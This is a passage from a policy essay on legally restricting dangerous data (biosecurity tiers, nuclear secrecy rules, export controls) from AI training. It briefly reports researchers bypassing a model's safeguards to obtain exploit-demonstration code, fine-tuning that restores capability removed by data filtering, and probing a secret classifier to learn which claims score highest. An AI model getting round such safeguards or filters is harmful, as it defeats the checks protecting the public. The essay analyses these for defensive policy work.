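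In the protein experiment, filtering out only some viral families made the 650-million-parameter model worse mainly at those families and left it about as good at the rest. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues conclude that data controls like BDLs could have a similarly concentrated effect, and they find this encouraging. But it also means the Board would have to name every family that matters.

The evidence on the other side comes from functional data on non-viral proteins, which would be classed as BDL-0. The team fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in such proteins. This closed 63 per cent of the model's original gap on viral proteins in one set of tests, and 33 per cent in another set less closely related to the training material. An unfiltered model given the same data also improved and stayed ahead, so the missing viral sequences still mattered.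 But unrestricted data had restored a useful part of the ability that the filter had removed, and a Board could hardly respond by restricting data on all proteins.

### Uptake in 2026

No government, major funder or public database appears to have adopted the tiers by early December 2026. Bloomfield and colleagues suggested that the NIH could write a first version of the rules if Congress was slow, but there is no sign that it has started. The lack of adoption is not surprising, because the framework is less than a year old.

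US policy on biological data has mostly moved towards pooling it. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets. In June 2026 Senator Todd Young proposed a bill that would have the Energy Department set up a single point of entry for researchers seeking biological data, especially data the federal government manages or funds. Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026) quotes him calling such data "a strategic national resource". The bill is meant to preserve existing privacy protections and prevent the Chinese Communist Party from exploiting the data. A single entry point would be a convenient place to check identities and log downloads if Congress ever wanted to add tiers.

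A memo from the EBRC (2026), an American engineering-biology consortium, is closer to the BDL approach. It recommends a managed-access system that links existing databases, a common vocabulary that lets software read their labels, and a single data-use agreement to replace the various ones now in use. It calls for broad access, with "proportionate controls for sensitive data". Machine-readable labels would make any later tier system much easier to apply.

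*House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (Starks, 2026) describes a September bill that would have the federal cybersecurity agency help protect biotechnology companies and sensitive genomic data from hackers. The owner of a dataset would still be free to publish it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, treats the governance of biological data as a separate part of prevention, alongside the governance of general AI models and of specialized biological tools. Wellcome, a British charity that funds research, writes that "the conditions that enabled open data are changing" and is inviting ideas on how to look after scientific data, but it has not committed to tiers.

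*BioTIER* (2026) divides biological text into three sets by risk, so that developers can test which questions a model refuses and build classifiers that keep risky text out of training data. A separate tag marks prompts about select agents, the pathogens that US health and agriculture officials regulate. The broadest set includes harmless biology and "close-to-boundary" items, such as commonly known facts about risky subjects, which are near the limit but still considered safe.

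## Turning a legal category into a filter

Software cannot apply a statute directly. Someone first has to decide how the legal category applies to particular types of document, and the regimes described so far differ considerably on this.

| Type of document | US export law | Restricted Data | Chinese important data | Biosecurity Data Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published virology paper | Not controlled | No | Probably not | Outside the scheme, which covers only new data |
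| Unpublished missile drawing | Controlled | Only if it reveals a nuclear warhead's design | Probably, if a company in China holds it and it is not a state secret | BDL-0 |
| Textbook chapter on fission | Not controlled | Presumed not | Probably not | BDL-0 |
| New annotated pathogen dataset | Depends on the pathogen and on plans to publish | No | Probably | BDL-2 to BDL-4, if the pathogen is a virus |
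| Public exploit write-up | Not controlled | No | Probably not, since the guide mentions unpublished methods | BDL-0 |
| Forum post compiling open sources on a weapon | Probably not controlled | Possibly, if the weapon is nuclear | Unclear | BDL-0, unless it contains new virus data |

Of the six datasets, only the one on pathogens could both teach a model something dangerous and be restricted under several regimes. But its classification depends on details such as the type of pathogen. Every tier above BDL-0 is defined in terms of viruses, so a dataset on a lethal bacterium would be BDL-0.

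The missile drawing is clearly controlled, but web crawlers will seldom find such drawings. They do find virology papers and exploit write-ups, which no regime in the table clearly restricts. A filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would probably remove the virology paper and keep the missile drawing, which contains none of the biological terms the filter matches. A filter based on export law would do nearly the opposite. Both filters would keep the textbook chapter.

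### From legal text to written criteria

Secrecy officials already have a tool for this step, the classification guide. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines it as a record of detailed instructions that "explicitly identifies whether specific information is classified". The Atomic Energy Act names only broad subjects, but an official can use a guide to look up whether a particular dimension or material is classified.

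The same regulations include a short public version of the criteria. Officials presume that six kinds of information are Restricted Data, including detailed designs of nuclear explosives and details of the critical steps in producing nuclear material. They presume that 14 other kinds are unclassified, including basic science and general descriptions of nuclear material production. For new information, the deciding official must also consider whether it would help terrorists, whether it is already widely known, and whether publication would benefit the public.

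These presumptions are probably the best existing model for a gate's criteria, but they would be hard to automate. One list includes the general description of a process, and the other includes the details of its critical steps. Both use the same vocabulary, so a keyword filter cannot separate them.

Biologists have begun to write criteria of their own. *BioTIER* divides each of its three risk sets into themes, and each theme into categories of specific methods or areas of knowledge. The set meant for exclusion from training data includes protocols for obtaining dangerous live pathogens. General methods of engineering viruses are in the next set down, which *BioTIER* would leave in models for vetted scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues want their tiers to specify viral families, data types and quantities. These criteria would suit databases better than web pages, because databases often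 record such things in labelled fields.

No set of criteria covers everything. When officials have no guidance for a document, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI* (RD is Restricted Data, and FRD and TFNI are categories split off from it) requires them to refer the question to the Energy Department's Director of Classification. The director has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance applies and 90 days to rule on information that is new. Until then, everyone must protect the document as secret. A developer could likewise leave doubtful documents out of the training data until an official ruled on them. But Reflection AI pretrained its Beam model in about three weeks, and most rulings would come too late for a run that short.

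### From criteria to labelled examples

The *Deep Ignorance* team had unusually good labelled examples for its classifier: 24,453 that experts had linked to weapons-related biology and 66,360 on biology in general. But nearly all were scientific papers, and the web also has lectures, news articles and exam questions on the same subjects. The team therefore had a language model rewrite each paper in the first group three times, in forms such as a lecture transcript or an exam, and had a larger model label about 75,000 web pages that the word list had caught.

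As a result, expert-labelled papers made up less than a quarter of the 67,517 restricted examples the team used to train its classifier. Rewrites made up about two-thirds, and the larger model labelled the rest. A statute would have to specify whether machine-made labels count, because few developers will have even this many expert labels.

Human labels are not perfectly consistent either. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020), two attorneys separately marked 447 paragraphs for the deliberative process privilege, which lets US agencies withhold internal policy discussions from people who request records. They agreed on 372 paragraphs (83 per cent), which gave a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 69 of the 75 disagreements, the same attorney marked the paragraph as privileged and the other did not, so that attorney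 was applying a broader category.

Many of those disagreements concerned the talking points that officials prepare before public appearances. After the attorneys discussed the problem, they agreed on every paragraph. One more written rule would have prevented much of the disagreement, but a filter trained on either attorney's first labels would have learned that attorney's reading of the law.

Agreement was lower in *Sensitive Information Detection* (2020), where three people marked 1,073 sentences from documents in litigation involving the agrochemical company Monsanto. Although they had a list of sensitive subjects and an introductory workshop, all three agreed on only 65.88 per cent of the sentences, and the kappa was 0.33.

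Trained officials also make mistakes in classifying national security records. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the US government, examined ten efforts to withdraw records that the National Archives had already opened to the public. Its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) found that these efforts had removed at least 25,315 records. In ISOO's samples, between 50 and 98 per cent of the records clearly still qualified for secrecy, depending on the effort. Officials seemed to have properly declassified and later wrongly reclassified at least 12 per cent of the sampled records.

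*BioTIER* avoids inconsistent labels by requiring consensus. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review. This should make the labels reliable, but it probably leaves out the cases that experts find hardest. *BioTIER* describes the present boundary of risk as "a gradient, not a solid line". A filter could do well on prompts that every expert agrees about and still be inconsistent near the boundary, where developers and regulators are most likely to disagree.

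### From examples to a threshold

The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could process only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so the team split long documents into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. This method can find one dangerous passage in a long report, but it cannot detect a report that is dangerous only because a reader can combine information from different chapters.

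The team set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which removed about five per cent of the annealing data. It also trained a model on data filtered with the same classifier at a threshold of 0.5, which removed only 2.02 per cent. The examples and the definition of restricted knowledge were the same in both cases, so the lower threshold alone accounted for more than half of the data removed at 0.0105.

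Secrecy law would favour the higher threshold. Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets the rules for most US secrets. It forbids officials to classify information if they have "significant doubt about the need", and the rules on Restricted Data have a similar provision. If a score of 0.0105 is read loosely as a probability, the document is almost 99 per cent likely to be harmless, but the experimenters removed such documents. A legislature that used a secrecy category to filter training data would have to either reverse the rule on doubt or accept a filter that let more restricted text through.

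Using a classifier as well as a word list seems to reduce safety very little. In a test that mixed papers with web pages, the word list caught 98.21 per cent of the restricted documents, but 56 per cent of what it caught was harmless. The team trained one model on data filtered by the word list alone and another on data where the classifier had reviewed everything the list caught. On the two stricter tests of weapons-related biology, the first model averaged 29.90 per cent and the second 30.50, against 39.66 for the unfiltered model. On general knowledge, the second scored slightly higher than the first, at 57.37 per cent against 55.53.

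### Labelling with secret criteria

Most developers could not label nuclear documents properly, because the detailed criteria are in Energy Department guides that are not public. Agencies must share these guides only with people who need them, even when a guide is unclassified. Only trained people with official authority may apply the guides, and only in subjects they know. Employees of government contractors can qualify, so a developer with a suitable contract might be able to get some of its staff appointed.

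Those employees would then be subject to what the regulations call the "no comment" policy, which bars anyone with access to Restricted Data from confirming whether information in the open literature is classified or technically accurate. The web contains many claims about how bombs work, some of them wrong, and an official who confirmed one would be telling an adversary which to believe. Labelling web pages as restricted would confirm claims in the same way, so the government would presumably have to keep the labels secret. It might also have to keep the filter trained on them secret, because anyone able to run it could submit several versions of a claim and see which scored highest.

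In other fields too, more precise public criteria would help developers but could also guide misuse. If a regulator published the exact laboratory steps a filter looks for, a would-be attacker would learn which steps matter and which of many thousands of papers to read. *Deep Ignorance* prints a random sample of 100 of its 6,178 blocked terms, which reveals little because most are ordinary biological vocabulary and they appear in no particular order.

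The rules on Restricted Data suggest a compromise: the government could publish the general areas and share the detailed guide only with people who need it. Developers outside that group would depend on officials to check their filters. A June 2026 US executive order already provides for classified benchmarking of models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

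### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear stockpile, found a way to build a classifier without sharing all their secrets. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to see it.

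Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It used examples from the NNSA to generate test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. The NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. Because the prompts were invented, the company did not have to show the government its users' conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that by August 2025 Anthropic had begun running the classifier on a limited amount of real traffic.

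Anthropic says that the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, with an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* gives the number of prompts as more than 300. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, the published figures also reveal roughly what share of the prompts were harmful:

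(100 − 96.2) ÷ (100 − 94.8) = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73

That leaves perhaps 80 to 100 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags three per cent of harmless prompts could, by chance, make no mistakes on a sample that small. At the same error rate, it would wrongly flag about 30 million of a billion training documents.

The classifier raised false alarms on real conversations when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging conversations that only discussed the news. A second tool, which looks at several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

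A classifier built for conversations would probably need rebuilding before it could screen training data. In a conversation, the request is often the best evidence of what someone intends, but a document contains no request. A history of the Manhattan Project and a set of warhead drawings might both help to answer the same worrying question, but only the drawings clearly belong in a restricted category. Questions are also easier for officials to label. The NNSA can agree that a question is worrying without confirming any fact, but if it judged a web page that contains an answer, it might breach the no-comment policy.

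Errors also have different consequences in a training-data filter than in a conversation classifier. Staff can clear a wrongly flagged conversation, and another safeguard may stop one that the classifier misses, but if a filter misses a document, the model trains on it. Anthropic's earlier work on filtering CBRN text showed that good scores on synthetic documents do not guarantee a safer model, so the nuclear classifier's results on synthetic prompts are weak evidence of how it would perform on web pages.

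The division of labour could still be useful for training data. An agency could write shareable indicators for documents and check a developer's filter against a secret test set. Telling the developer only the overall error rates would reveal much less than giving a verdict on each page.

### Errors in a billion documents

The invented example from the beginning shows how accurate such a filter would have to be. By catching 95 per cent of the 100,000 restricted documents in a billion and wrongly flagging one per cent of the rest, the filter missed 5,000 restricted documents and removed about ten million harmless ones:

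restricted share of removals = 95,000 ÷ (95,000 + 9,999,000) ≈ 0.9%

Wrongly flagging fewer harmless documents helps a great deal:

| Harmless documents wrongly flagged | Harmless documents removed | Restricted share of removals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 999,900 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 99,990 | 48.7% |

In the last row, the filter wrongly removes only a hundredth as many harmless documents. Even so, about half of what it removes is harmless, and the same 5,000 restricted documents stay in the training data.

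A developer could probably tolerate losing ten million documents, one per cent of the total. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 35 million of 410 million web documents without a marked effect on the model's general knowledge. The developer could also pay people to check the removals, which would take about 83 people a working year at one minute per document. But if the reviewers wrongly cleared one restricted document in ten, they would put 9,500 back, and the number left in the training data would nearly triple to 14,500.

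The 5,000 missed documents are a harder problem, because nobody knows which they are. They could contain a large share of the restricted facts, since the same fact often appears in many places. Suppose each restricted fact appears in 20 documents and the filter misses five per cent of documents at random. The chance that at least one copy of a fact survives is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent. A small model might not learn much from a single copy, but it is an open question whether a very capable one would.

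Real filters miss some kinds of documents more often than others. One trained mostly on English scientific papers will probably do worst on translations, transcripts and slang. The figure of 95 per cent also assumes that the correct label for every document is known. If two experts agree on 83 per cent of documents, the same filter would get a different score depending on whose labels were used.

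### Whether a training set is a compilation

The arithmetic counts each document as either restricted or harmless, but sometimes the danger comes from combining documents. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the individual items do not, and that meets the order's usual standard for classification.

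The order would not apply to most training sets, because it covers only information that the US government owns, controls or has commissioned. The rules on Restricted Data have no such limit. They allow a compilation of many unclassified pieces to be classified if its "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value. If no guide covers the compilation, the Director of Classification decides.

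A general web crawl fits this doctrine badly. In *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), Quist, a classification officer at an Energy Department site, argued that a collection of unclassified items should stay unclassified unless the compiler has added something of substance, such as an expert's choice of which items are reliable. Quist reasoned that without such an addition, an adversary could gather the same items independently. A developer that collects billions of pages with a crawler adds very little expert judgment about weapons.

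The documents that a filter removes fit the doctrine much better, because they are a selection, made with expert help, of the most dangerous text in the crawl. A trained model may fit too, since it can pick out relevant facts from thousands of sources and relate them to each other. But in both cases the sensitive compilation exists only after the developer has collected the data, so the doctrine is little help in deciding what to collect.

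Contrary to Quist's position, the Defense Department has held that combining unclassified items can occasionally justify secrecy. In 1982, a federal appeals court accepted this argument for the readiness ratings of the Army's 168 major combat units, although an Army regulation had treated a single unit's rating as unclassified.

Even officials who accept the doctrine have trouble applying it. Quist cites a puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 together are secret, which leaves it unclear how to classify a list of 23 silos, or of 499. A filter that checks one document at a time would not detect that it had let through the last location needed to complete the list.

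Quist proposed classifying one or more of the key pieces so that nobody could assemble the whole from what remained. A gate could do the same by removing only the few documents that supply a missing step. To find these pieces, Quist would have officials assume that any reader is highly qualified and knows all the related unclassified information. That assumption was cautious for a human reader in 1991, but it is a fair description of a large language model. Applying it would make labelling much harder, because an expert would have to judge each document against everything else in the training set. In published science, the key piece is also often in several papers already.

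### Translations, summaries and synthetic text

Secrecy law protects information regardless of its wording. The regulations on Restricted Data define information as facts, data or knowledge, "as opposed to the medium in which it is contained". Under Executive Order 13526, people who reproduce, extract or summarize classified information must carry its markings over to the new document. A translation of a secret report is therefore as secret as the original, and so is any summary that includes the secret part.

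This system depends on the writer knowing the source is secret. A web page that translates or paraphrases a restricted document usually carries no marking and may not mention its source, so a filter has to recognize the content itself. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* was built for an English-language web corpus and would miss most of a Russian translation. China's training-data standard deals with this by requiring separate filtering tools for each language.

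Data derived from a restricted source should not always be restricted too. Bloomfield and colleagues put viral protein structures in BDL-1 whether they come from an experiment or a model's prediction, because another model could learn from either. But they suggest that secure research environments store summaries of genetic sequences instead of the sequences where possible. A summary may be less sensitive than its source, though it can also be more sensitive, as the Beijing laboratory's ranking of mutations was.

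Synthetic text from an unfiltered model is harder to trace, because the model may have drawn on thousands of documents and doesn't mark its output. Under the rules on Restricted Data, someone with the proper authority must review output from a classified computer system unless it is already properly marked. A gate could similarly require developers to filter everything an unfiltered model had written, whatever its subject, before training another model on it.

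The filter would have to recognize restricted facts in new wording. The rewritten papers in *Deep Ignorance* should help, because they give the classifier examples of the same material written as a lecture or an exam. They would help less if the unfiltered model had combined public facts into a method that no paper describes, since nobody would have labelled an example of it.

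## Who could be made to comply, and at what point

Even an accurate filter won't keep dangerous data out of a model unless someone has a duty to run it. A law could place that duty on the organization that holds the data or the developer that collects it, or it could regulate the training run or the release of the finished model. Laws already apply at all four points, though they were written for other purposes.

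| Point | Existing law | Who is liable | Knowledge or intent | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder releases data | ITAR | Whoever exports the technical data | None for a civil fine; wilfulness for a crime | 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation |
| Developer collects data | US copyright law | Whoever makes the copy | None, though wilfulness raises the damages | $150,000 in statutory damages per work |
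| Training run | EU AI Act | The model's provider | Intention or negligence | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Model release | EAR | Whoever exports the model | None for a civil fine; wilfulness for a crime | 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation |

The holder of unpublished data usually knows what it has. A contractor that drew a missile bracket knows that the drawing is controlled, so a court can fairly ask why the contractor let others obtain it. Biosecurity Data Levels would also put the duty on the holder. But a duty on holders does nothing about material that is already public, which is most of what a crawler collects.

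Copyright law shows that ignoring a duty that applies when data is collected can be expensive. The June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but it did not excuse the company's downloading of millions of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to give up any model.

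Applying copyright's strict liability to dangerous data would be harsh on developers. In the invented example of a billion documents, a good filter still missed 5,000 restricted ones. A developer acting in good faith would owe $3.75 million at copyright's ordinary minimum of $750 per work, or $150 million at $30,000 per work, the most a court can award when the infringement is not wilful. A negligence standard like the EU's would suit filtering better, because a court could ask whether the developer had used a reasonable filter and run it properly.

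The AI Act imposes some duties during training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which can be well before the run ends. US regulators have acted only after training. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Deletion is the only penalty here that removes what the model learned. A regulator might hesitate to order it for a frontier model that was very expensive to train and had millions of users.

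Release is the easiest of these events for a regulator to see, because companies announce their models. It also comes last, when the knowledge is already in the weights. US officials have twice applied export law to AI models at release, both times without regulating the data.

### A control on weights that ignored the data

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last week of the Biden administration, added an entry for the weights of advanced models, ECCN 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. It covered closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anyone sending such weights out of the United States would need a licence, and the bureau would presume against granting one for most countries. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, such as Japan and Germany, could use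 an exception if they met security conditions. The rule put no new limits on using a model through a programming interface.

In its explanation of the rule, BIS warned that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could help non-experts make weapons. But it chose computation as a "reasonable proxy" for performance, and expressly excluded data collection and curation from its count of training operations. Two models with the same architecture and the same amount of training would therefore have had the same legal status, even if one developer had removed every virology paper from the training data and the other had removed none.

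The threshold would also have missed small models with dangerous knowledge. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token of training. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, this gives

6 × (6.9 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (5.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations,

or less than one four-thousandth of the threshold. Those models were too weak to worry anyone, but a specialized biological model can also be small. BIS did promise to consider better measures of capability as they became available.

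BIS exempted open weights because it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, the best closed models were more capable, and open release helped small companies and independent safety researchers. It judged that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now". It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because nobody would have reason to steal them.

The exemption also covered further training of an open model, up to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or a quarter of the original training, whichever was higher. By the same rule of thumb, 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is more than a million times the compute used in the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Under the exemption, a user could have fine-tuned an open model on any amount of existing virology text without needing a licence for the result.

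Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the new administration announced that it would rescind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Officials were told not to enforce it, and a formal repeal was to follow.

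The repeal had still not appeared a year later, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, accepted that the planned repeal was not yet final because the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The office also decided that the instruction not to enforce it was itself the kind of rule that agencies must submit to Congress.

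As GAO notes in that decision, only the Commerce Department may investigate and punish violations of these controls, so nobody else could have enforced 4E091. Copyright owners, by contrast, can sue when a government does nothing. A training-data gate based on export law would also depend on Commerce for enforcement, and an administration that disliked the gate could stop enforcing it by issuing a press release.

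### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were one model with different safeguards, like the later 5.2 versions, and Mythos went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards, getting it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

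At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Under the rule on deemed exports, that included Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order came with a threat of criminal charges.

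Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Reuters (2026), which saw a copy, reported that the letter did include a general fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

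The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. The company later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could write the same demonstration.

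Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos but, as Mayer Brown points out, kept the requirement for Fable. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

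Throughout the dispute, nobody had to change or even disclose the training data. The government objected to something the model could do, and Anthropic resolved the objection by adding another check on requests and answers. The weights still contained whatever had made the technique work. Such an order gives other developers a reason to improve their safeguards, but only a weak reason to filter their data before training.

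### Speed, criteria and the courts

The order stopped a service used by hundreds of millions of people within hours, and the episode lasted 18 days. A regulator could use the same power against a model trained on forbidden data. But if the law required that data to stay out of training, the developer could not fix the model by adding a new classifier. It would have to train the model again, and even Reflection AI's fairly modest training run took about three weeks. For training data, a rule that developers can read a year in advance is therefore more useful than a power to act within hours.

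The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce often uses these letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular customers in China. They are private and usually concern a named buyer. This one covered every foreign person and came with no public criteria, so other companies could not tell whether a similar weakness in their own models would lead to a similar order. A private letter is an even worse way to give an industry a list of data to leave out of training, because the other developers would never see it.

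Mayer Brown suggests a more open method under the same law. BIS could publish technical parameters in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list for items that have no entry yet. That would at least create a common standard, although the duty would still apply only to exports.

The legal basis for the order was also doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and partly on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries. That regulation is a poor fit for an order that covered, for example, a nurse in Canada. The Export Control Reform Act gives Commerce broad powers over dual-use technology, and Cremean (2026), in *AI Export Controls*, interprets it as covering commercial AI. But it is much less clear that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

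In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export. The House of Representatives evidently considered this a real gap, because it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a chatbot to machine-readable object code. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Questioning a chatbot thousands of times to train a copy is much the same kind of reconstruction.

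The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion for published software. That argument seems weaker, since Fable's users never received a copy they could pass on.

Anthropic did not sue the government over the letter before the controls ended, but a customer did. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, leaving the court little time to rule. An order can therefore do most of its damage before any judge considers it, and a company that needs the agency's goodwill may prefer to negotiate.

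An essay in War on the Rocks proposes a statutory agency to avoid this. The government would have the burden of proof, each restriction would need an independently validated finding and a written decision, and orders would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. Courts would review the result. A gate on training data would need much the same protections, but earlier, because a developer has to know before the training run begins whether officials accept its filter. An appeal that succeeds after three months would come too late to put the documents back.

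### Rules on training data in the EU, California and Congress

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the data itself. Besides the public summary, developers of general-purpose models must document where their data came from and how they cleaned and filtered it, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose systemic risks, which their developers must assess and reduce. The code of practice that accompanies the Act includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among these risks.

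The code's examples of safety measures include "filtering and cleaning training data", training the model to refuse, and checking what users ask. A developer that kept every virology paper in its training data and relied on refusals could probably comply if it could show that the remaining risk was acceptable. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict or recall a model, so it could in principle press for better filtering. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not name any dangerous data that developers must exclude from training.

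The code's copyright chapter is less noticed but a better precedent. Developers who sign it agree not to crawl websites that European courts or authorities have recognized as persistent large-scale pirates, and it provides for a public page linking to the official lists. This is a narrow restriction on training data at the point of collection, in which public bodies decide what is covered and software can apply their decisions. It works because whole websites are often devoted to piracy, whereas hazardous biology is scattered through journals that nobody would want to block. The code is also voluntary. When it opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

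California's AB 2013 requires a developer to post a summary of its training data before making a generative model available to people in the state. The law sets no penalty, so the state would presumably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair business practices. A developer that did no safety filtering can comply by accurately saying so. Developers need not publish anything about a model they built for national security and supply only to a federal body.

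Congress is considering three main proposals, none of which is law yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Transformer describes no power over training data as such.

The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it offers little basis for requiring developers to filter training data. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and a regulator might withhold approval until the developer had filtered its data and retrained the model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could affect what data goes into a training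 run, but a court would probably want clearer language from Congress before letting an agency exclude published papers, particularly given the free-speech problems.

### Training outside the country

A gate that applied only to training in the United States would give developers a reason to train elsewhere. The 2025 rule addressed this by covering foreign models above the threshold if their developers had trained them on chips subject to US controls, as nearly all chips used for such training then were. The EU instead relies on access to its market, requiring developers that offer a model in Europe to comply wherever they trained it. Either method could support a rule on data, though the chip method would probably become less effective as China makes more of its own chips.

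Cloud companies could carry some of the duty. The *AI Diffusion Rule* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists as a warning sign a cloud provider helping certain foreign-owned companies train a model covered by 4E091. After abandoning that rule, BIS relied on controls that depend on what suppliers know. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a policy that applies catch-all controls to chips used for training. A cloud company can easily measure how much computation a customer buys, but it generally cannot tell whether the customer's files include a paper on influenza, and most customers would object if it looked.

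International agreement is a long way off. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements under an indicator that combines data governance, supply-chain security and open-source governance. The indicator is so broad that a country could do well on it without restricting any dangerous data.

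Only a few countries may matter, however. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, say that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of frontier computing power. Compatible rules in those two countries would cover most frontier training runs. Small biological models would remain a problem, because a university almost anywhere can train one.

### Open models and small developers

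No gate can remove knowledge from a model people have already downloaded. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared in July 2026, two weeks after the dispute over Fable ended. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in tests by British and American government institutes, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, though testers had switched off their safeguards. On a separate set of 41 tasks involving flaws in a web browser's code, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

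BIS's reason for exempting weaker closed models also applies to data. If an open model already has a body of dangerous knowledge, removing that knowledge from a new model of similar ability protects very little. Restricting data is most useful when open models do not yet have the knowledge it contains or cannot yet use it well. This favours restricting newly produced data and starting early, because every open model released without filtering leaves less knowledge to protect.

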